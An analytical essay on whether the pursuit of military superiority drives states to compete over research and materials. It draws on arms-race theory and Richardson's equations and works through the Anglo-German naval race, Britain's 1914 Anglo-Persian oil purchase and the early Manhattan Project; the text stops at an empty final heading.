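# Does military superiority drive competition over resources and knowledge production?

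## The question and the theories that answer it

Military superiority means having stronger forces than a rival. Governments have long cited it as a reason to pay for laboratories and weapons projects, and to secure oil, uranium, minerals and, more recently, computer chips. They usually argue that a rival is ahead or soon will be, and that falling behind would be dangerous. Political scientists and historians disagree about how much this argument explains these decisions. The same programmes also bring contracts to firms, budgets to armed services, work to scientists and standing to governments, and any of these benefits could have been the real reason for the spending, with the rival cited to justify it.

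Most of the theory comes from the study of arms races. Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) defines an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. This excludes many build-ups, because a government may also expand its forces to help industry, to reduce unemployment, or to build a force it thinks it needs regardless of what other states do. Huntington's example is the United States Navy of the 1880s and 1890s, which grew with no apparent connection to any other fleet.

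### Three links

The idea that military superiority drives competition over resources and knowledge combines three hypotheses, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. The first is that the desire for superiority leads states to spend on research. The second is that the same desire leads them to compete over materials. The third is that capability claims drive both the spending and the competition. Capability claims are public or secret statements, whether true or false, about what weapons or technology a state has or will soon have.

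The link to research is clearest where states compete over the quality of weapons. Huntington separated quantitative races, in which states accumulate more of the same arms, from qualitative ones, in which they try to field better arms, and he thought qualitative races were safer. Qualitative races depend on laboratory research. Limits on numbers can also strengthen the case for research funding. In 1972 the US Senate held hearings on the first agreements with the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons. The strategist Colin Gray (1974) recorded in *The Urge to Compete* that the assurances attached to those agreements included "vigorous" research and development to maintain technological superiority.

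How much a state will pay for research also depends on how dangerous it thinks falling behind would be. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes this as the central disagreement in the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

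Competition over resources is older than arms races, and for a long time it was how states competed for power. In the age of mercantilism, Huntington wrote, governments measured power by money and gathered wealth that they could later turn into armies. In the eighteenth century they measured it by territory, because the size of an army depended on population and, in a farming economy, population depended on land. Armaments became the measure only in the nineteenth century, once the great powers had occupied the available colonies and nationalism had made provinces hard to barter. A modern claim that an arms race caused a scramble for some material therefore needs more evidence than that the two happened together.

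A state can also want another country's oil without seeking military superiority. Jervis observed that countries that cannot supply themselves must try to keep supplies flowing in wartime, and he thought this need helped to explain why Japan pushed into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. He argued that the motive would disappear if an international authority could guarantee access. The effort to secure supplies also tends to reinforce itself. Once Britain depended on imports in peace and war, it needed a navy able to prevent a blockade, and a navy of that size threatened every other state that had valuable trade.

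Claims about a rival can justify a project even when they concern something that does not exist. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off; if both did, the advantages would cancel out at some expense. The author favoured building, although the Russian railway was only hypothetical. Jervis pointed out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

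### Superiority and security

Military superiority is relative, so two rivals cannot both have it. If both make it their policy, at least one must fail. One state may lead at sea while its rival leads on land, but they then dispute which of the two counts. In favourable conditions, however, both can have a good deal of security, meaning safety from attack and coercion.

Nuclear weapons give the clearest example. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. Both sides can have this capability at the same time, and Jervis argued that a state that has it does not need to match every missile the other side adds. American officials in the 1960s decided that 400 "one-megaton equivalents" would suffice. Gray reported that this figure made sense in economic theory but then failed because of domestic defence politics and competition with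 the Soviet Union.

One reason such limits fail is that superiority can matter because people think it does. Jervis reasoned that if either government believes having more missiles will help it in a confrontation, it will stand firmer, and the advantage becomes real. He thought the United States could reduce this advantage by patiently saying it was meaningless, since other countries took their views of the nuclear balance largely from the American debate. Public language can also obscure the competition. Huntington noticed that states which describe their aims in absolute terms, such as an impenetrable defence, are often hiding from their rivals that they want relative superiority, or hiding from themselves that they are competing at all.

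### The security dilemma

Even states that want only safety can end up competing. John Herz (1950) named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each fears attack and gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and what Herz called the "vicious circle" begins.

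Jervis explained the logic with two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who all cooperate catch a stag and eat well, but any of them can desert to chase a rabbit. Applied to arms, each state likes mutual disarmament best, then being armed while the other is not, then an arms race, and last of all being disarmed while the other is armed. Such a state arms only because it doubts the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state likes being armed while the other is not best, so it has an offensive reason to arm as well as a defensive one. The difference between these rankings is close to the difference between wanting security and wanting superiority, but an outside observer may not be able to tell the two kinds of state apart, because they may buy exactly the same weapons.

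Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its land or to protect one's own. This involves how much a state must spend to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces, which mainly affects arms races, and whether it is better to strike first, which mainly affects whether a crisis turns into war. The second variable is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Fixed fortifications are recognisably defensive because they cannot cross a border, but tanks can be used to defend or invade. Jervis combines the two variables into four situations.

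| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but both sides' needs may be compatible |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; offensive arms give warning | Doubly stable |

Leaders' beliefs about these variables can matter more than the facts. Before 1914 most European governments thought that the attacker had the advantage, and they armed and planned accordingly. The war showed that trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis thought that the same powers would have been in the safest of the four situations if they had understood the available weapons correctly.

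Research makes the second variable harder to apply. Jervis's example was research on finding missile submarines. A state that wanted to reassure its rival could give up this research, since finding the rival's submarines is the first step in disarming it. But the state might also need the research to learn how its own submarines could be found. The research is the same for both purposes, so the rival has grounds for alarm in either case.

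In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) used a formal model of two states to argue that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions.

Whether a government was right to arm is a separate question from why it armed. A government may answer a real rival with the wrong weapons, and a shipyard's lobbying may happen to produce a fleet the country needed. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Charles Glaser distinguished build-ups that fit a state's international situation from those that do not. Arming remains the best policy, even if war follows, when it is the best way to protect the state's security and other vital interests. A build-up that fits the situation poorly leaves the state less secure and makes war needlessly likely. The right policy also depends on what the rival wants. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser contrasted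 a greedy rival, for which the standard prescription is deterrence, with an insecure one, whose fears a build-up may deepen.

### Rival explanations

According to the action-reaction explanation, states arm mainly in response to what their rivals do or seem to do. Its supporters usually conclude that restraint by one side should lead to restraint by the other.

Supporters of the domestic-interest explanation attribute arming to the services, firms, laboratories and politicians within the state that gain from it. These groups all use the foreign rival to justify arming. According to Gray, the agencies of the US Department of Defense fought "the real contest" with one another and with the budget office, and the Soviet Union gave that contest general legitimacy. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in 1961 that each superpower "is running an arms race with itself".

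A related view holds that technology and commerce drive the competition. Engineers pursue what has become feasible and firms pursue what will sell, while the military is one buyer among several or starts buying later. This view is hard to dismiss because dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, so a government that says it is buying military strength may be subsidising an industry it would have wanted anyway.

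States also seek prestige by acquiring what great powers are supposed to have. Gray noted that British leaders accepted that Germany in the early 1900s, and the United States after 1918, had no immediate warlike intent in building large fleets. They still reacted with alarm, because a fleet built for show is hard to tell from one built to fight. Gray also cautioned that different parties on each side of an arms race take part for different reasons, so each explanation is best treated as part of the cause.

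### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson gave the action-reaction explanation a mathematical form after the First World War. Let *x* be the first side's arms and *y* the second side's:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the speed at which that side's arms grow. The term *ky* is the first side's response to its rival's arms, and *k* measures how strongly it responds. The term −*ax* is the slowing effect of cost and weariness, which increases with the arms the side already has. The constant *g* covers whatever pushes the side to arm regardless of its rival's present forces. Richardson had grievances in mind, but *g* could also include domestic interests or prestige, and a negative *g* would represent goodwill. The terms *lx*, −*by* and *h* are the corresponding terms for the second side.

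If all four coefficients are positive, arms settle at a stable level only if *ab* > *kl*. One extra unit of arms on the second side eventually leads the first side to add *k/a* units, which leads the second to add a further (*k/a*)(*l/b*) units. That product is below one when *ab* > *kl*, so each round is smaller than the last and the race settles, whereas if it is above one, the rounds keep growing. Jervis similarly argued, without equations, that where defence has the advantage, each side can restore its safety with a smaller addition than the one that alarmed it, so the two sides reach an equilibrium.

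An example with invented numbers shows how a false capability claim can increase arms on both sides. Let *k* = *l* = 0.5, *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10. Arms stop changing when *x* = 0.5*y* + 10 and *y* = 0.5*x* + 10, so both sides settle at 20. Now suppose the first side believes that the second has twice its real arms. It responds to 2*y*, so its equation becomes *x* = *y* + 10, and the two sides settle at 40 and 30. The second side ends up with 50% more arms than before, even though it judged the first side's arms correctly. If the first side overestimates threefold, they settle at 100 and 60. If it overestimates fourfold, the stability condition fails and the build-up never stops.

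Both sides also settle at 20 if *k* and *l* are zero, so that neither responds to the other, and *g* and *h* are raised to 20. We therefore cannot tell from historical totals alone whether two countries with equal and growing arsenals are in a race or ignoring each other.

James Fearon's main objection to Richardson's model, in *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), is that its states don't choose how much to build or whether to attack. In Fearon's simplest model, two equal states choose in each period whether to add a unit of arms and whether to attack, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times the defender's arms. If both states are patient enough and value conquest enough, they build until one unanswered addition would no longer be enough to win, and then they stop. They stop at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(*m* − 1). Each side builds one unit if an attacker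 needs a three-to-one advantage, three units at 1.5 to one, and eleven at 1.1 to one. The level also rises when states find it harder to see what the other is building. In a version where only one state values conquest, the other state, which wants only security, arms more on average, so a large arsenal is weak evidence that a state wants conquest.

### The case against action-reaction in the Cold War

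The best-known attack on the action-reaction explanation is Gray's. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), Gray argued that the United States and the Soviet Union did not fit the picture of two swordsmen thrusting and parrying. A major nuclear weapon took about ten years to go from the first decision to full service, so a planner trying to counter it would be preparing for a weapon that might never exist in that form. Soviet planners worked to five-year plans and were committed to keeping weapon design bureaus and factories employed. Gray estimated that Soviet military effort grew about 4 per cent a year from the mid-1960s, roughly in line with the economy, while American effort rose and fell.

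American weapons programmes also had domestic causes. President Carter's plan for the MX missile called for 200 missiles moving among 4,600 shelters. Its defenders had to justify it by the Soviet threat, but Gray traced the number 200 to a compromise between the Air Force and a senator who feared the force would look too capable of a first strike.

Gray did find some Soviet reaction to American arms. A large and lasting increase in the American budget would eventually show up in total Soviet spending, and Soviet forces adapted to particular American weapons in fine tactical detail. But he could not find a reaction programme by programme. He also admitted that almost no direct evidence existed on the motives behind individual Soviet weapons, so he and his opponents both had to rely on technical inference.

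The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours nuclear modernisation, revived the argument in a 2020 study. The institute's co-founder, Keith Payne (2021), introduced the study in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. He called the idea that American programmes drive the race, and that American restraint would end it, "generally bogus". His colleague David Trachtenberg quoted Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Both men pointed to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Its supporters had expected it to slow the growth of Soviet offensive missiles, but the largest growth came afterwards.

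This is good evidence against automatic, matching responses and against the hope that restraint will always be returned, but weaker evidence against the idea that rivals react to each other. Payne also held that American initiatives since the 1960s were reactions to Soviet arms and foreign policy, which is the action-reaction explanation applied to one side. And he cited a Soviet negotiator, General Nikolai Detinov, who said the 1972 treaty had freed resources for a new generation of missiles. On that account, the Soviet Union was still responding to its rival, because it moved money once American defences were no longer a worry.

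Richardson's equations can express this lopsided version. The first side stays as in the illustration, but the second ignores it (*l* = 0) and arms for its own reasons (*h* = 20). Both again settle at 20. If the first side's own push to arm then vanishes (*g* = 0), its arms fall to 10 while the second side's stay at 20. If each side had responded to the other, the same change would have brought the second side down to about 13. Gray's camp and the arms controllers disagree largely about how strongly the second side responds to the first, which is the size of *l*.

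### What evidence would tell the explanations apart

The obvious first test is timing, measured from the decision to build a weapon. A missile with a ten-year lead time that enters service just after a rival's new weapon cannot be a response to it. If the action-reaction theory is right, spending should change soon after news of a rival's weapon. If domestic interests drive spending, it should follow budget cycles, elections and the end of old contracts. In Gray's account, American spending fits neither pattern neatly. It surged after shocks such as the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and Afghanistan in 1979, which were political events, not new weapons.

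The size of a response to a threat can be more telling, because it should bear some relation to the threat. Once a figure like the 200 MX missiles is traced to a domestic bargain, it supports the domestic-interest explanation even if the threat was real. Jervis's remark that seizing a transport route alarms others more when the route has no commercial value suggests a comparable test for materials. Commerce is a weaker explanation when a state stockpiles more of a metal than its industry could use, or pays far above the market price for control of a mine.

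Public speeches reveal little about motives, because a service chief, a contractor, a scientist and a frightened president all have reason to cite the rival. Private records are better evidence, especially where they show that officials thought the threat smaller than they claimed, or argued over prestige and contracts. But historians have long known far more about American decisions than Soviet ones, and the side with open archives will tend to look more driven by domestic politics.

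Intelligence estimates need the same care. A worst-case estimate describes the most a rival could do, not what it probably will do, and either side in a dispute can use it. In 1980, Gray wrote, the CIA reportedly predicted that the Soviet Union might answer the MX plan with well over 20,000 warheads on land-based missiles. The agency based the figure mostly on strategic logic, with little Soviet evidence, and its director was using the estimates to argue against building the MX.

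The most informative evidence comes when a claim proves false, as did the "missile gap", the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. If the claim was driving the spending, its exposure as false should slow the programme or at least reduce support for it. If spending continues under a new justification, the claim was probably not what sustained it. Even this test is flawed, because the mistaken build-up can provoke a real one. In the illustration, the rival has gone from 20 to 30 in response by the time the first side learns the truth, and officials who want to continue can point to that increase.

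## The Anglo-German naval race and Britain's turn to oil, 1898–1914

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships. Writers often call this the first modern arms race, but Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, considers that label misleading. The case is still a good test of the theories, because a false claim about capability helped to double one year's British shipbuilding programme, and because the new ships burned oil, which Britain hardly produced.

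### The navy laws and the two-power standard

In 1889 Parliament adopted the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, then those of France and Russia. By 1900 imports supplied 58 per cent of the calories Britons ate, so ministers treated command of the sea as a matter of survival, but the standard still required superiority.

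Under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German Imperial Naval Office from 1897, the navy laws of 1898 and 1900 began a long programme that, as Bönker describes it, would eventually give Germany two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. Tirpitz reasoned that a fleet of that size might lose to the Royal Navy but could do enough damage to leave Britain exposed to France and Russia. He expected Britain therefore to avoid a war and accept Germany as an equal world power. This reasoning, which became known as the "risk" theory, assumed that Britain would stay on bad terms with France and Russia, but Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

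Britain's naval build-up began before Germany's. According to Hansard (1911), the official record of parliamentary debates, British spending on new warships and their guns rose from about £5 million in 1894–95 to £8.7 million in 1896–97, when Germany was spending little more than £1 million a year and had no navy law. Bönker writes that British planners worried mainly about France and Russia until well after 1906, so Britain was reacting to rivals in those years, but not mainly to Germany.

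### Dreadnought

The Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906. Compared with the best battleships of a few years earlier, she displaced nearly 18,000 tons instead of 12,000, reached 21 knots instead of 18, carried ten 12-inch guns instead of four, and used steam turbines instead of piston engines (Brose 2014, *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*). Britain soon added battle cruisers, which had similar guns but gave up some armour for speed.

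The new battleship was faster than its predecessors and carried more than twice as many heavy guns, which made every older battleship a poor opponent. Britain had the most to lose because it had the most battleships, with 39 built or building in 1904 against Germany's 24. Both countries started from nothing in the new class, so Germany, which could never have caught up with Britain's old total, could hope to match its new one. But Britain had a head start, with seven of the new ships in service by the end of 1909, and Germany now had to pay for much larger vessels.

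Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, began the design in late 1904. In Brose's view, Fisher wanted ships that could face any potential enemy. Tirpitz treated the design as a challenge to Germany. The German naval attaché in London reported the plans early in 1905, and by autumn Tirpitz had decided to match them. Germany's 1906 navy bill provided for three large ships of the new type a year, and the 1908 bill raised this to four a year for four years. The 1905 decision is good evidence that Germany was reacting to Britain, because it followed so soon after the news.

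### The scare of 1909

Britain ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. That winter the Admiralty, which ran the navy, warned the cabinet that Germany was secretly building ahead of its published timetable. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, reconstructed the warning from Admiralty files. Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by the spring of 1912 if it kept to the timetable. The Admiralty now expected it to have 17 and thought 21 possible, against Britain's 18.

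David Lloyd George, the finance minister, and Winston Churchill, also in the cabinet, opposed a large programme. Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy), had taken office as an economiser but asked for six ships and then eight. The admirals on the Admiralty board threatened to resign together, and the public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government ordered four ships outright and made four more conditional. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, Britain had laid down all eight by May 1910. In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten.

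The best-known source of the alarm was H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, an arms manufacturer. In May 1906 he told the government that Krupp, Germany's main gunmaker, was greatly enlarging its works. Gun production limited how fast a country could build dreadnoughts, because their guns and turrets took longer to make than their hulls. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an account on the campaign website Arming All Sides, points out that Mulliner's own factory was short of work and treats his claims as entirely false.

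Seligmann's evidence suggests that Mulliner played a much smaller part. The officer responsible for naval equipment noted on the 1906 letter that he wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". The Admiralty already knew that Krupp was expanding, and its attachés had seen the new buildings. It learned of the early orders from Captain Herbert Heath, the naval attaché in Berlin, after a German newspaper reported in October 1908 that shipyards had already received orders for two battleships of the 1909 programme.

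The Admiralty then turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who was a senior manager at Vickers, another large arms firm. When the Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, Dawson walked out on the ice in front of it and saw work on a battleship's keel, weeks before the official contract date. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year. Seligmann presumes that the Admiralty trusted Dawson because of his naval background. But Vickers, like Mulliner's firm, stood to gain from new orders, so discounting Mulliner had not freed the Admiralty's intelligence from commercial interest.

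Much of what these men reported was true. In March 1909 Tirpitz admitted that he had promised two contracts early, and said he had done so to get a better price. He added that if a yard had already started work, it had done so to avoid dismissing its workmen. Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, later claimed to have told Fisher in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to give their yards work during a slump. A German decision made for domestic and commercial reasons thus looked in London like an attempt to overtake the Royal Navy.

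The forecast of 21 German ships was a worst-case estimate, and it wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. Captain Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, thought Germany could complete its ships in little more than two years. German yards took 36 to 40 months, partly because the navy kept changing designs and partly because Krupp and a partner firm, which had a near-monopoly of armour plate, delivered it late. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, defended planning for the worst case by saying that what mattered was "what they can do when the need arises".

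There is strong evidence that the Admiralty believed Germany had placed orders early. The historian Nicholas Lambert has argued more generally that the Admiralty "exploited public perceptions of a challenge for political and budgetary advantage", but Seligmann cites a private letter in which one board member gave a colleague the same figures of 17 and 21. An internal handbook of 1913, which had no propaganda purpose, still stated that Germany had allotted the contracts early. These documents are weaker evidence that the Admiralty's judgement was disinterested, and Seligmann allows that officers who already distrusted Germany may have read their suspicions into the reports.

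British spending did not fall when the forecast proved wrong. McKenna presented estimates of £40.6 million for 1910–11, according to Hansard (1910), and by Brose's figures Britain spent £48.8 million on the navy in 1913. But Germany passed another navy bill in 1912, which gave the Admiralty a real increase to cite, so the continued spending does not necessarily show that the programme never depended on the false forecast.

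### Money and the limits of the race

The table below compares the two navies. The figures for spending on new ships come from Hansard (1911), the 1914 totals from Bönker, and the rest from Brose.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships built or building, 1904 | 39 | 24 |
| Naval spending, 1904 | £36.8m | £10.7m |
| Spending on new ships and their guns, 1908–09 to 1910–11 | £34.5m | £29.4m |
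| Naval spending, 1913 | £48.8m | £23.8m |
| Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or building, 1914 | 45 | 26 |

German naval spending rose from 29 per cent of the British level in 1904 to 49 per cent in 1913. The comparison is rough. Churchill, who took over the Admiralty in 1911, pointed out that the British estimates included £3.8 million for pensions, reserves and other items with no German equivalent (Hansard, 1912). Historians also count the ships differently. Bönker's figures put Germany at 58 per cent of the British total in 1914, short of Tirpitz's two-thirds target, but Brose counts only 37 British ships, which would put Germany at 70 per cent.

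Both countries reached the limits of their tax systems, Germany first. Until 1913 its central government could tax only consumption, and it borrowed to pay for half of its new dreadnoughts. Britain had an income tax, and Lloyd George's 1909 budget raised more money but caused a constitutional crisis. Churchill later told Parliament that this budget had allowed Britain to build warships on such a scale without new taxes or loans (Hansard, *Navy Estimates 1912-13*).

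Germany also had to pay for a large army. Russia's army spending rose from £39.4 million in 1904 to £75.8 million in 1913, and in Germany a new pressure group, the Army League, campaigned for more men and weapons. After 1911 German shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent as army spending climbed. In 1913 the German army received £78.3 million and the navy £23.8 million. That October Tirpitz feared that the British lead and the loss of funds would mean "the whole fleet policy" had been in vain. The shift fits the action-reaction explanation, but Germany was reacting mainly to a rival on land.

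Diplomacy did little to slow the race. In 1909 Germany offered to build more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in a continental war. Britain refused, because Germany could then have defeated France and Russia. Bönker also stresses that shipbuilders, parties and newspapers in both countries had made the naval programmes very hard to cut. Popular navy leagues and public ship launches made the fleet a mark of national standing, regardless of the exact ratio of British to German ships.

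Another historian, Jon Sumida, has explained Fisher's new ships largely by finance and technology, with Fisher looking for a cheaper way to keep Britain's worldwide naval lead. For the years before 1906, this explanation fits the evidence better than rivalry with Germany does. It is less convincing for 1909, when the cabinet approved a large building programme because it had accepted an estimate of German ship numbers. Party politics affected how Britain paid for the ships and how loudly the opposition demanded them, but the ministers who wanted to limit spending gave way only because of the intelligence on Germany.

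### What the engineers learned

The race spread new engineering quickly but did not produce all of it. Charles Parsons built his first steam turbine in 1884 to generate electricity, and navies later adopted turbines because they made ships faster. Advances in gunnery owed more to naval demand. In 1905 the Japanese fleet defeated the Russians at ranges of 5,000 to 10,000 yards. By 1914 admirals were preparing to fight at 12,000 to 16,000 yards. A shell took more than twenty seconds to travel that far, and both ships were moving, so crews had to measure the range, predict where the target would be, and aim all the guns from one central position.

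Brose judges that Germany was ahead of Britain in fire control by 1914. It had stereoscopic rangefinders, which let operators plot ranges faster, more practice with central control of the guns, and better-trained controllers. Germany's fleet was smaller than Britain's, so it had good reason to compete on quality.

### From coal to oil

The demand for faster ships also changed their fuel. *Petroleum, Politics, and Persuasion* (Henry, 2021) quotes Churchill's later summary of oil's advantages. An oil-fired ship was faster than a coal-fired ship of equal size, reached full speed much sooner, and could travel 40 per cent further on the same weight of fuel. It could refuel from tankers at sea in calm weather, while a coal-burning fleet had to keep sending a quarter of its strength into harbour to refuel. In 1909 the navy created its first flotilla of ocean-going destroyers that ran only on oil.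 The navy's yearly oil consumption grew from 1,200 tons in 1902 to 277,850 tons in 1912.

Britain had plenty of coal but almost no oil, apart from what it could extract from Scottish shale. A ship built to burn only oil could not switch to coal. By June 1914, nearly 250 British warships, built or under construction, depended wholly or partly on oil, although coal still drove most of the main battle fleet. The pursuit of military superiority led directly to dependence on a foreign material. Churchill told Parliament that Britain could not let the advantages of oil "pass to other nations", for whom naval strength mattered less.

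### The Anglo-Persian purchase

In 1901 the investor William Knox D'Arcy obtained the right to look for oil in three-quarters of Persia. His venture struck oil in 1908 and the next year became the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP. The company misjudged its oilfields, opened its refinery three years late, and by 1913 could not meet its creditors' demands. Royal Dutch Shell offered to buy it.

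Henry's archival study follows Charles Greenway, who led Anglo-Persian, as he sought money to keep the company independent. In September 1912 Greenway alerted the Foreign Office to Shell's ambitions. He stressed repeatedly that Shell was 60 per cent Dutch and that Germany could put pressure on the Netherlands. The Foreign Office took up his case because it wanted to keep other powers away from the Persian Gulf and the route to India.

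The Admiralty at first refused to consider his proposals. It changed its mind after Greenway and the Foreign Office argued that a merger would let Shell set the price of the navy's fuel. The Treasury objected to a twenty-year commitment to "so speculative a business". Churchill then sent a commission to Persia under Admiral Slade, who had directed naval intelligence during the 1909 scare. The commission called the concession "a most valuable one" and recommended that the Admiralty take control of the company.

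Under the agreement of May 1914, the government paid £2.2 million, nearly all of it for ordinary shares, and received 51 per cent of the company. The government could also appoint two directors, who could veto anything that touched foreign or military policy. The company would supply six million tons of fuel oil over twenty years, an average of 300,000 tons a year, which was more than the whole navy had used in 1912. Yet Churchill said the contract would cover less than half of the navy's needs, so the Admiralty must have expected its consumption to more than double. The government kept the contract's prices secret. On 17 June, seven weeks before Britain entered the war, the House of Commons approved the money by 254 votes to 18 (New Zealand Herald, 1914).

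Churchill's speech that day, printed in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914), made a surprising case for a strategic purchase. He argued that the navy would never run short of oil if it could pay for it and protect the tankers. An enemy able to stop oil ships could also stop grain ships, and would win the war that way. He said Britain had already stored enough oil for many months of fighting, and he called supply "a problem of peace and a problem of price". The navy was paying more than double what it had paid a few years earlier, which Churchill blamed on the large oil companies, though he admitted that world demand had also risen. If Britain lost the Persian field, he said, the navy would pay more for oil from elsewhere. One member objected that at least half a dozen companies in Trinidad, outside Shell's control, would be glad of the government's help.

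The agreement's stated grounds were instead "purely naval", namely the need for direct control of part of the navy's oil supply. Henry concludes that the government justified the purchase by naval need but that commercial concerns first inspired it. Ronald Ferrier, a historian of the company, put this more strongly: "it was Company necessity, not national policy".

The timing gives Ferrier some support. Greenway made his approach in 1912, and Churchill announced only in July 1913 that the Admiralty ultimately wanted to own and produce its oil. But the navy was interested before Greenway's approach. Churchill had already set up two inquiries into oil supply, in December 1911 and July 1912. He also told Parliament that the Admiralty had looked to Persia for about a decade and had helped to recruit Anglo-Persian's first chairman.

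Without an oil-burning fleet, the government would have had little reason to put public money into Anglo-Persian, but it could have supplied the fleet without buying into the company. Ordinary contracts and a large reserve could have kept the ships fuelled, and by Churchill's own account they would have done so in war. Greenway's need for capital and the Foreign Office's interest in Persia better explain why the government became a shareholder. The contest over the oilfield was mainly with Shell, and Germany figured in it only because of fears that it might influence Shell, which was partly Dutch.

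### Do states fight for oil?

In *Black Gold and Blackmail* (2020), the political scientist Rosemary Kelanic argued that great powers take precautions in peacetime because a rival could coerce them by cutting off their oil. How far they go depends on how much oil they must import and how easily an enemy could interrupt the imports. A state in moderate danger may stockpile oil or develop its own fields, while one in severe danger may try to conquer a producer. Britain in 1914 imported nearly all its oil but, if Churchill was right about the navy, ran little risk of losing it. Britain's measures, a reserve and a block of shares, roughly match what Kelanic's theory would predict.

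Emily Meierding, another political scientist, examined about a century of international conflicts in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) and concluded that states very rarely start major wars to seize oil. Conquest usually brings poor returns because fighting damages the wells, local people resist, other governments retaliate and foreign companies hesitate to invest. States already at war do fight over oilfields, but those fights do not explain why the wars began. The nearest exceptions, in her account, are Japan's attack on the Dutch East Indies in 1941–42 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. She argued that both governments acted because they believed the United States was set on destroying them. Japan attacked after the United States cut off its oil, the kind of danger that Kelanic expects to drive a state to conquest.

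## The atomic bomb and the attempt to control uranium, 1939–1949

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began with a warning about a rival's weapon and uranium mines. Uranium was harder to replace than Britain's oil in 1914, which Britain could have bought from several sellers. Every atomic bomb depended on uranium, since plutonium, the other bomb material, is made from it, and geologists knew of only a few rich deposits.

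### A German bomb as the reason to start

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard. Einstein wrote that a single bomb of a new type, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the whole port (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). As evidence of German interest, he noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He and Szilard also told Roosevelt that the United States lacked good ore, and indirectly asked for research funds (Library of Congress, 2020). Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee. According to the Department of Energy's official history, he did so because he believed the country could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs.

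British physicists then estimated in the *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, that about 25 lb of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, would have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month, and the first material might be ready by the end of 1943. The committee knew little about German work beyond an effort to obtain heavy water, which is useful in reactors, but it reasoned that its own methods would occur to "any capable physicist". It also argued that the work would not be wasted even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, because "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon.

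American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, as the project moved from research to building plants. In June the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready. As Wellerstein pointed out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), Compton had no access to intelligence on Germany. His worst-case estimate assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones and might have started earlier. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but it also served Compton's aim of speeding up the work. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare.

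The project soon outgrew its budget. A wartime progress report held by the National Security Archive put the total cost at about $400 million and described enemy progress as "substantially unknown". General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge since September 1942, reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the project had spent $1.493 billion by the end of March 1945. By the end of 1946 the total was about $2.19 billion. The bomb still cost less than 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein found that 125,310 people were working on it at the peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, and he estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945.

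### Alsos and the end of the German threat

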